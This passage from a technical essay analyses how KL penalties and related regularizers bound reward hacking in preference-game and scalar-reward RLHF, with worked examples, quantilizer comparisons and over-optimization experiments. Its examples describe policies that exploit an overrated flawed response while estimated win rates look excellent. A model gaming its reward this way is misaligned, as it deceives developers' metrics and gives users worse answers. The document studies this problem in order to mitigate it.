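Suppose that $\mu$ writes long answers half the time, that readers don't care about length, and that $\hat P$ gives a long answer a 55% chance of beating a short one. Then $\pi^* = \mu$, and $\hat\pi$ multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.05/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.1$, long answers rise from 50% to 62.2%. The error in a long answer's estimated win rate against $\pi^*$ is 0.025, because half of the opposing answers are long too, so the bound on the rise is 12.5 points, close to the actual rise of 12.2. At $\tau = 0.008$, the same five-point bias makes 99.8% of answers long.

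Errors that are small on every pair can't make a policy much worse at winning true comparisons, even when they change its behavior completely. The two versions of the regularized game have identical penalties, so replacing $\hat P$ with $P^*$ changes any payoff by at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\hat\pi$ has a payoff of at least $\tfrac12$ against every rival under $\hat P$, it has a payoff of at least $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ under $P^*$, for every $\tau$. The stability bound is more useful for properties that the comparisons don't measure well, such as length, tone, or refusal rate.

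Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss in payoff, at $(2/\tau + 10/\tau^3)\,\varepsilon^2$. Because the error is squared, the bound shrinks quickly as data accumulate. They need accurate estimates only of each response's win rate against $\pi^*$, not of every pair. But the factor $1/\tau^3$ is about 2 million at $\tau = 0.008$. For an error of size $\varepsilon$ on every pair, their bound improves on the plain loss of $\varepsilon$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.083 at $\tau = 1$, below 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.1$, and below about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at $\tau = 0.008$.

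Real preference models probably don't have uniformly small errors. At $\tau = 0.008$, the stability bound restricts the policy only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.016. A model that accurate would predict the majority preference on every pair except near-ties. Munos and colleagues report a peak accuracy of about 78% for their preference model on a test set of high-confidence comparisons. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of the misses, but probably not all of them.

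### Large errors on rare responses

Now let $E$ be a set of responses on which $\hat P$ may be wrong by any amount, up to rating the worst response as unbeatable. The stability bound is useless here, since with $\varepsilon = 1$ it restricts nothing unless $\tau$ exceeds 0.5. What remains is the likelihood-ratio limit that Wu and colleagues prove, which holds for any preference function and any set of responses:

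$$\pi_\tau(E) \le e^{1/\tau}\mu(E).$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. If the reference produces flawed responses once in a billion, the equilibrium produces them at most about 22 times in a million. At a reference rate of one in ten thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no protection.

If $\hat P$ is exact on all pairs that don't involve $E$, the rest of the policy also stays close to what it should be. The two preference functions can then disagree only when at least one of the two responses lies in $E$. The right side of the equation above is therefore at most $\hat\pi(E) + \pi^*(E)$, and

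$$D \le \sqrt{\frac{e^{1/\tau}\mu(E)}{2\tau}}.$$

For the one-in-a-billion flaw at $\tau = 0.1$, this puts the whole policy within about one percentage point of $\pi^*$.

The KL ceiling gives a second limit on $\pi_\tau(E)$. Sorting responses into "in $E$" and "not in $E$" can only lower a KL divergence, and the entropy of a yes-or-no variable is at most $\log 2$. Together these facts give $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) \ge \pi(E)\log\frac{1}{\mu(E)} - \log 2$ for any policy $\pi$. Since the equilibrium's divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$,

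$$\pi_\tau(E) \le \frac{1/(2\tau) + \log 2}{\log\big(1/\mu(E)\big)}.$$

This bound falls only with the logarithm of $\mu(E)$, so it is far weaker than the likelihood-ratio bound for very rare flaws. At $\tau = 0.1$, it still allows the one-in-a-billion flaw in 27% of responses. But it starts to restrict the policy for more common flaws, since it drops below 1 once $\mu(E)$ is under 0.3%, whereas the likelihood-ratio bound does so only once $\mu(E)$ is under 0.005%.

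The KL version is also more practical because developers can replace $1/(2\tau)$ with the KL divergence they measure, whether or not training reached the equilibrium. But the resulting bound can be weak. If a trained model's divergence from its reference is 10 nats, a flaw that appears in one in a billion of the reference's responses could still appear in up to 52% of the trained model's.

### One flawed response, worked through

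In the simplest case of a large error, the reference policy gives a flawed response $h$ with probability $p$. The preference model $\hat P$ assigns probability 1 to $h$ beating every other response and treats all other pairs as ties. In truth, $h$ loses to every other response, and the other pairs do tie.

As in the earlier game where response A always wins, the equilibrium under $\hat P$ multiplies the odds of $h$ by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$. With $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds,

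$$\operatorname{logit}\pi_\tau(h) = \operatorname{logit} p + \frac{1}{2\tau}.$$

The equilibrium's true win rate against the reference is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\,[\pi_\tau(h) - p]$. The table shows the outcome when the reference produces the flaw once in a million responses ($p = 10^{-6}$).

| $\tau$ | Share of $h$ at equilibrium | Likelihood-ratio limit on the share | KL limit on the share | True win rate against $\mu$ |
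|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00016% | 0.00027% | 8.6% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 41% | 49.99% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | none | 77% | 48.9% |
| 0.036 | 52% | none | none | 24% |
| 0.02 | 99.999% | none | none | under 0.001% |

The share of $h$ rises abruptly from 10% to 90% as $\tau$ falls from 0.043 to 0.031. A developer who halves the penalty from 0.05, which seemed safe, ends up with a model that almost always gives the worst available answer. That model wins nearly every comparison with the reference under $\hat P$, so the training metrics look excellent.

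Both limits hold, as they must, but the likelihood-ratio limit is uninformative below $\tau = 0.072$, where $h$ is still very rare. The KL limit stays informative down to $\tau = 0.038$, just above the value at which $h$ becomes the usual answer. For this kind of flaw, the KL limit therefore gives the better estimate of where the danger starts, even though it looks looser.

At $\tau = 0.008$, the value from the summarization experiments, $h$ becomes the majority answer whenever its reference probability is above about $7 \times 10^{-28}$. Even the exact 50-token summary described earlier, at about $10^{-26}$, is above that threshold. With a milder error, where $\hat P$ gives $h$ only a 60% chance of being preferred to each alternative, $h$ becomes the majority answer when its reference probability is above about four in a million.

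These figures describe the exact equilibrium, which training may never reach. A training run that samples a few million responses will almost certainly not sample one with probability $10^{-26}$, so it may never find such a flaw. In that case the protection comes from limited search rather than the penalty, and it weakens as developers train for longer. It also fails where milder versions of the flaw are common. If $\hat P$ favors each step, training can move a policy from one unnecessary citation to three and then to ten, without first having to sample the ten-citation version by chance.

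### A real improvement can make the flaw worse

The flaw in this example multiplied its odds by $e^{1/(2\tau)}$, which is much less than the worst case of $e^{1/\tau}$. A small change to the example brings it closer to the worst case. Suppose that the reference also gives, 1% of the time, a good response $g$ that readers prefer to any ordinary response. The preference model gets this right, but it still rates $h$ above everything, including $g$. Solving the fixed-point equations gives these equilibria:

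| $\tau$ | Good response $g$ | Flawed response $h$ | Ordinary responses | Win rate against $\mu$ under $\hat P$ | True win rate against $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 32% | 0.01% | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.08 | 81% | 1.5% | 17% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 97% | 3% |

At $\tau = 0.05$, the flawed response $h$ now makes up 38% of responses, compared with 2.2% when there was no good response to learn. Ordinary responses lose to $g$ as well as to $h$, so their win rate drops once $g$ is common. Because $\hat P$ wrongly rates $h$ as unbeatable, learning $g$ widens the gap in win rate between $h$ and an ordinary response from $\tfrac12$ toward 1.

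The last two columns show the usual pattern of over-optimization. As the penalty weakens, the estimated win rate keeps climbing, while the true win rate rises to about 90% and then collapses. An average win rate against $\mu$ can hide a serious flaw for some time. At $\tau = 0.05$, the policy still beats the reference in a majority of true comparisons, even though more than a third of its responses are the worst available.

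The example also shows that the penalty can't distinguish a real improvement from a flaw when both have the same reference probability and the same win rate under $\hat P$, because the equilibrium treats a response according to those two numbers alone. The penalty lets through responses that are common enough under $\mu$ and holds back the rest. This helps if valuable improvements are more common under $\mu$ than exploitable flaws, and if $\tau$ is set so that the penalty holds back only the flaws. That may often be true, since a supervised model already writes many good answers. But nothing in the game ensures it, and a developer who doesn't know what the flaws are can't tell where to set $\tau$.

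For a flaw of ordinary frequency, the guarantee requires regularization so strong that it also severely limits how much the policy can learn to favor good responses. Suppose that $\hat P$ overrates a behavior that the reference policy produces 1% of the time. The likelihood-ratio bound guarantees that this behavior stays below 10% only if $\tau \ge 0.43$. At that strength, a response that truly beats every rival, when the rivals all tie with one another, rises from 1% to just 3.1%. The guarantee is informative when the flaw is exponentially rare in $1/\tau$, or when $\tau$ is so large that the policy learns little from any preferences.

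### Quantilizers cap the ratio directly

An older proposal from AI safety research is based on the likelihood ratio instead of a KL penalty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. A $q$-quantilizer ranks actions by an imperfect measure of their value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, which might represent what a human would do. To apply this to a language model, one could use $\mu$ as the base distribution and rank responses by their estimated win rate against $\mu$.

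A $q$-quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The guarantee follows in one line. If each response carries some hidden cost $c(y) \ge 0$, which nobody has to know, then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \mu(y)\,c(y).$$

The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies whose expected cost is bounded in this way.

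The same algebra works for the regularized equilibrium, with $e^{1/\tau}$ in place of $1/q$, so we can convert between $\tau$ and $q$. A cap of 10 corresponds to $\tau = 0.43$ and a cap of 100 to $\tau = 0.22$. Setting $\tau = 0.008$ corresponds to a quantilizer with $q \approx 5 \times 10^{-55}$, which is in practice a plain maximizer.

For a given amount of risk, the quantilizer also gains more from the preference model. In the example with $g$ and $h$, a 0.01-quantilizer gives the flawed response $h$ 0.01% of the time and the good response $g$ 99.99% of the time. The regularized equilibrium that holds $h$ to about the same share, at $\tau = 0.13$, gives $g$ only 32% of the time. Under the KL penalty, the policy shifts toward preferred responses gradually, in proportion to an exponential, so even a small margin of safety against $h$ greatly reduces the share of $g$. The comparison slightly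 favors the quantilizer because $q = 0.01$ happens to match the frequency of $g$ in the reference policy. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer would give $g$ only 10% of the time.

Most weaknesses of quantilizers carry over to the KL penalty. The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. For example, quantilizing each token separately with $q = 0.5$ allows a likelihood ratio of $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, for a 50-token response. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Large harms and large benefits can then cancel in the average over the base distribution, and a selection that keeps the harms may lose the benefits.

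Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when the proxy can overrate an action without limit but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If errors are unlimited in both directions, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. Carey also warns that methods which maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation can lose without limit, since they may settle on a single action that had zero probability in the demonstrations. This objection does not apply to the exact regularized equilibrium, because it never leaves the support of $\mu$.

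Carey's experiments checked the theory in three simulated tasks: a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball. In all three, the quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximize a faulty reward. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, at $q = 0.01$. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers had only samples from the demonstrations and could only approximate the right distribution, a problem that language-model training shares.

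### Distance and harm

These bounds all limit how often a kind of response occurs, but the harm also depends on what the response says. Raising the frequency of dangerous medical advice from one response in 10,000 to one in 1,000 adds about 0.0014 nats to the KL divergence. Switching from an even mix of formal and casual responses to entirely formal ones is harmless, but it adds 0.69 nats and so incurs a penalty about 500 times as large.

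The KL penalty measures the distance between the policy's and the reference policy's distributions of responses, regardless of how uncertain $\hat P$'s predictions are in the region the policy moves into. This is the main criticism of KL regularization that Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) make in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*. The same coefficient applies where $\hat P$ is accurate and where it is unreliable, so in practice the penalty tends to be too weak in some places and too strong in others. They add that even a well-tuned penalty often holds back learning.

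The equilibrium adds no response that $\mu$ excludes, but a language model gives every token some positive probability, so the reference rules out nothing unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a version of this problem in which the reference is a Bayesian prediction of what some trusted policy would do. Such a predictor can give weight to actions that the trusted policy would never take, because it has not been able to exclude them. They prove, using algorithmic information theory, that a KL constraint to this kind of reference does not reliably control an advanced agent. The systems of 2024 were too weak to show the exact failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found some evidence that the result matters in practice. They suggest replacing the principle in their title with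 "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which would restrict an agent wherever there is real doubt about what the trusted policy would have done.

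## How does this compare with the KL-penalty argument for scalar-reward RLHF?

Scalar-reward RLHF uses the same KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy $\mu$, but it maximizes reward instead of win rate. Most of the differences between the two guarantees arise because a win rate cannot exceed 1, whereas a scalar reward has no built-in maximum.

### The scalar optimum

The RLHF objective has an explicit solution. Define the policy

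$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\mu(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. Lambert derives the formula in much the same way. The formula has the policy on one side only, unlike the fixed-point formula for the game, so the rewards determine the optimum directly.

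The log likelihood ratios of two responses differ by $(r(y) - r(y'))/\beta$. If all rewards lie in an interval of width $R$, the same argument as in the game puts every likelihood ratio between $e^{-R/\beta}$ and $e^{R/\beta}$. If there is no such interval, no value of $\beta$ limits the ratio. The average distance behaves similarly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\|\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi_\beta) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]}{\beta}.$$

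The numerator in the game was a win-rate margin of at most $\tfrac12$, whereas in scalar-reward RLHF it is the gain in expected reward, which is limited only by the range of the reward model's outputs.

Errors in the reward pass through the same exponential. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious part. The exponential turns this sum into a product, so the spurious part multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. An error that adds 5 to a response's reward multiplies its odds by $e^{5/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. A small example in the paper shows that RLHF can make acceptable responses rarer even though the reward seemed accurate during training.

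### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked when a KL penalty is enough to get good outcomes from a faulty reward. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $X$ is the error. Their answer depends on how often extreme values occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ as $t$ grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

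*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed over responses from $\mu$, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from $\mu$. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold $t$ to some small value $a$. Expected reward rises by roughly $at$ or more, and the KL divergence is about $a\log(a/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of exceeding $t$ under $\mu$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so a higher threshold gives more reward per nat of KL divergence.

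Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t \ge 1$, which makes its average 1.5. A policy that scores above a million in one response out of a thousand has an expected reward of about 1,500 and a KL divergence from $\mu$ of only 0.034 nats. With an exponential tail, where the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require about 1,500 nats, whatever threshold replaced the million.

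The other 999 responses in a thousand are just like those of the reference policy, so the policy is hardly more useful than $\mu$. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the formula for $\pi_\beta$, a heavy tail makes $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no maximum. A model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded. Whether the problem arises in practice depends on how well a heavy-tailed distribution describes those rewards over the range that training can reach.

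In the preference game, a policy's estimated win rate against any fixed opponent can exceed that of $\mu$ by at most the total variation distance between the two policies, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A policy 0.034 nats from $\mu$ can therefore gain at most 13 percentage points under $\hat P$, however inaccurate $\hat P$ is.

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove a more reassuring theorem. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit and that $V$ and $X$ are independent under $\mu$. The result depends mainly on independence. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, and under independence the second factor leaves the distribution of $V$ unchanged. As long as $Z$ is finite, the policy is therefore exactly as useful as one trained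 on an error-free reward with the same $\beta$, although the error moves it farther from $\mu$.

The paper acknowledges that real errors probably aren't independent of utility. Some weaker assumptions sound sufficient but aren't. In one of the paper's examples, utility has a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of utility. The error is nonzero only for responses with utility between −1 and 1, where it varies more than utility does. The highest rewards then come from large positive errors on mediocre responses. As the penalty weakens, the policy concentrates on these responses, so its utility cannot exceed 1 in the limit.

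To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Some texts were made of random tokens and others were written by Llama 7B-chat. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high Starling rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, while gaining less than 0.03 in reward.

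That search covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and a later attack was more successful. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe TOMPA, a method that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally large rewards. They agree that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. So the tails seem light where developers usually sample, but this seems less safe to assume for text that an optimizer might find. There is still little theory for the second case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for faulty models with light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

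If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the KL penalty would not reduce true utility, yet experiments regularly find that it does. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because errors and utility are not independent, since the responses with the largest errors may have features that people dislike. They conclude that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

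### Near-certain preferences

Rewards can also become extreme on ordinary text. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a case where everyone prefers one of two responses. The Bradley–Terry model can express a preference probability of 1 only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then never gives the other response, regardless of the KL coefficient. The KL penalty constrains the policy less as preferences approach certainty.

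Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer one response to another and the data include three comparisons of the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three favor the more popular response. The observed preference is then 1, and a reward fitted exactly to the data has an infinite gap between the two responses. With only one comparison per pair, the gap is always infinite.

In practice, reward models don't fit the data this closely. They share weights across millions of responses, and developers regularize them, so the fitted gaps stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial for keeping an RLHF policy near $\mu$. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, loses this protection. On their account, an imperfectly fitted reward model provides some of the restraint that people might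 credit to the KL penalty.

### An exact comparison

To compare the two methods, give them the same preferences. Suppose that response A beats every other response with probability $q$, that the others tie among themselves, and that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The game raises the log-odds of A by $(q - \tfrac12)/\tau$, as derived earlier. In RLHF, the reward of A exceeds the others by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so its log-odds rise by

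$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For $q$ near one half, the logarithm is approximately $4(q - \tfrac12)$, so setting $\beta = 4\tau$ makes the two methods respond equally to weak preferences. The last two columns of the table give the reference probability that A needs to become the majority answer when $\tau = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

| Probability that A is preferred | Log-odds shift, RLHF | Log-odds shift, game | Reference probability needed, RLHF | Reference probability needed, game |
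|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.10/\tau$ | $0.10/\tau$ | 27% | 27% |
| 0.9 | $0.55/\tau$ | $0.40/\tau$ | 0.41% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | $1.15/\tau$ | $0.49/\tau$ | 0.001% | 0.74% |
| 0.999 | $1.73/\tau$ | $0.50/\tau$ | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.68% |
| 0.999999 | $3.45/\tau$ | $0.50/\tau$ | $10^{-15}$ | 0.67% |

Up to a preference of about 0.9, the difference is modest. Above that, the game's shift barely changes as the preference rises, while the RLHF shift keeps growing. A different conversion between $\beta$ and $\tau$ would change the numbers but not this pattern, because the logarithm has no upper bound.

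The bottom two rows are hard to tell apart using preference data. When A wins a comparison, raising the model's predicted probability of that result from 0.999 to 0.999999 lowers the training loss by only 0.001 and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it doubles the RLHF shift. An RLHF policy can therefore depend heavily on a part of the reward model that the data barely constrain.

Bradley–Terry rewards also add up over small steps. Suppose each extra citation gives an answer a 60% chance of beating the version with one fewer. Each step adds 0.41 to the reward, so 20 extra citations add 8.1. With $\beta = 4\tau$, this raises the log-odds of the version with 20 extra citations over the version with none by $2.0/\tau$. In the game, the log-odds between any two responses can shift by at most $1/\tau$, however many steps separate them. If these two versions are the only responses, the shift is just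 under $0.5/\tau$.

This advantage disappears when $\tau$ is so small that the cap restricts almost nothing. At $\tau = 0.008$, for example, a response preferred with probability 0.999 gains 62 in log-odds in the game and 216 in the matched RLHF problem.

### Bounded payoffs without a game

A defender of RLHF can reply that the cap comes from the payoff and has nothing to do with the opponent. A remark by Ye and colleagues supports this. They point out that one could play the same game for the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, instead of the probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model this payoff equals $r(y) - r(y')$, and the first player's objective becomes

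$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)\Big) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\mu)\Big).$$

Neither player's choice affects the other's problem. Each simply solves an RLHF problem, and the likelihood ratios are as unlimited as the rewards.

The cap also holds when the opponent is fixed. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues study objectives of the form $\mathbb{E}[\Psi(P(y \succ y'))] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$, where $y'$ comes from a fixed policy and $\Psi$ is any nondecreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds function and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the solution is the RLHF policy. Their own method, IPO, uses the identity for $\Psi$. With $\mu$ as the fixed policy, its solution multiplies $\mu(y)$ by $e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\tau}$ and normalizes, so all likelihood ratios lie between $e^{-1/\tau}$ and $e^{1/\tau}$. In the example with A, this solution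 is identical to the regularized equilibrium.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) obtains such a cap from an ordinary reward model. Its method, Preference as Reward, replaces the reward $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a response from the reference policy $\mu$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the estimated probability that the new response beats the reference response. Its average over many reference responses is the estimated win rate against $\mu$, so maximizing that average with a KL penalty gives the best response to $\mu$.

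They tested the method on Gemma2-2B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without reshaping, the learned reward kept rising while answer quality collapsed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the trained model's length-controlled win rate against its supervised starting point was 0.1% without reshaping and 70.8% with Preference as Reward.

A bound alone didn't guarantee success, though. Fu and colleagues also tried a bounded sigmoid whose steep part lies at higher rewards, and the model still learned to exploit the reward later in training. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean led to a win rate of 0%, perhaps because those limits rise along with the policy's rewards. They attribute much of the benefit of their method to PPO's critic, a network that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. The benefit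 was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. The experiments are thus good evidence for bounded, well-centered rewards, but they don't show that the cap on likelihood ratios caused the improvement.

It also matters whether the objective squashes the reward of each response or the expected reward of the whole policy. Kwa and colleagues consider the second case. If the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can nearly maximize this objective by very rarely giving responses with enormous scores. The near-optimal policies then stay close to $\mu$ and are no more useful than $\mu$.

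However, bounding discards information about how much is at stake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Win rates have the same limitation. An answer wins 100% of its comparisons whether everyone finds it slightly clearer or everyone prefers it because the alternative is dangerous.

### Why KL is weak even for bounded rewards

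Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the form of the penalty is also at fault. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward model's error on response $y$. If $\mu$ generated the training comparisons, more data can make the average of $\Delta^2$ under $\mu$ small. But the trained policy $\pi$ produces a different mix of responses. Rewriting its average error as a weighted average under $\mu$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

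$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \;\le\; \sqrt{C_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Delta^2]}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\|\mu).$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)$ between the trained policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\mu$ is the average of $(\pi/\mu - 1)^2$ under $\mu$. It limits how large an error can be on responses from $\pi$ if it is small on responses from $\mu$.

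The KL divergence can be small even when $C_\pi$ is very large. Suppose a policy produces a response 10% of the time, and that response has a probability of one in a billion under $\mu$. The policy's KL divergence from $\mu$ can be only 1.75 nats, but its $C_\pi$ is about 10 million. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.0001 under $\mu$ could then have an average error of 0.3 under this policy.

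Huang and colleagues therefore add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence in the penalty. Write $\rho(y) = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$. At the optimum, the quantity $r(y) - \beta\,[\rho(y) + \log\rho(y)]$ is the same for every response. The smallest ratio is at most 1, so the bracket is at most 1 for that response. If rewards lie in an interval of width $R$, the bracket is at most $1 + R/\beta$ for every other response, and hence

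$$\rho(y) \le 1 + \frac{R}{\beta}.$$

With KL alone the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$.

The same step works in the preference game, since it needs only the best-reply condition and payoffs with a range of 1. With the mixed penalty, no response could become more than $1 + 1/\tau$ times as likely as under $\mu$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is 11 instead of 22,000, and at $\tau = 0.008$ it is 126 instead of $2 \times 10^{54}$. As with a quantilizer, a similar drawback is that the bound also limits good responses. At $\tau = 0.1$, a truly better response that $\mu$ gives 1% of the time could not rise above 11%.

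Huang and colleagues prove that their RLHF method, given $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, trains a policy that falls short of any rival $\pi$ by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C_\pi/n}$. The data need to cover only that rival, not every policy that training might consider. They also construct a problem in which the shortfall of DPO shrinks only as $1/\log n$, whatever the value of $\beta$, while that of their method shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. With a million comparisons, those rates are about 0.07 and 0.001, before constants. The constants can be large, since the general bound contains a factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 for $R = 5$. The proof also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, where the target is an equilibrium, they show that no method can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover a single policy.

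On a summarization task at the usual DPO settings, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data, the chi-squared method had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO had 55.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. With $\beta = 0.005$ and four passes, the chi-squared method had 51.6% and DPO had 0.5%. The chi-squared term mainly protected against a bad choice of settings and did little to improve the best result. Some of that protection is unsurprising, because adding a term to the penalty makes it stronger at the same $\beta$.

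A chi-squared penalty also helps against heavy tails. By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the gain in expected reward is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_\mu(r)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\mu)}$, which is finite whenever the reward has finite variance under $\mu$. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove related bounds for Rényi divergences, whose order-2 member is $\log(1 + \chi^2)$. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards raised to powers of up to 10, keeping the sign, to make the tails heavy. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Raising rewards to a power this way doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so it would not have affected a payoff that recorded only the winner of each comparison.

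### Measurements of over-optimization

Experiments on over-optimization still follow a design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced in 2022. A "gold" reward model labels comparisons in place of people, and a proxy reward model is trained on those labels. They found that as the policy moved away from $\mu$, gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and later fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

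The 2022 study didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects this curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. They prove that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference, trained on $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

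$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving farther from the reference cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimization. They therefore recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that each proxy could produce closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the fitted curves explained 95% to 99% of the variation. This growth is slow because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

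These experiments selected or reweighted responses from pools of 8,192 per prompt and did not train a policy. A flaw that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses would be missing from almost every pool. The results therefore describe over-optimization against fairly common errors, and a long training run might also find rarer ones.

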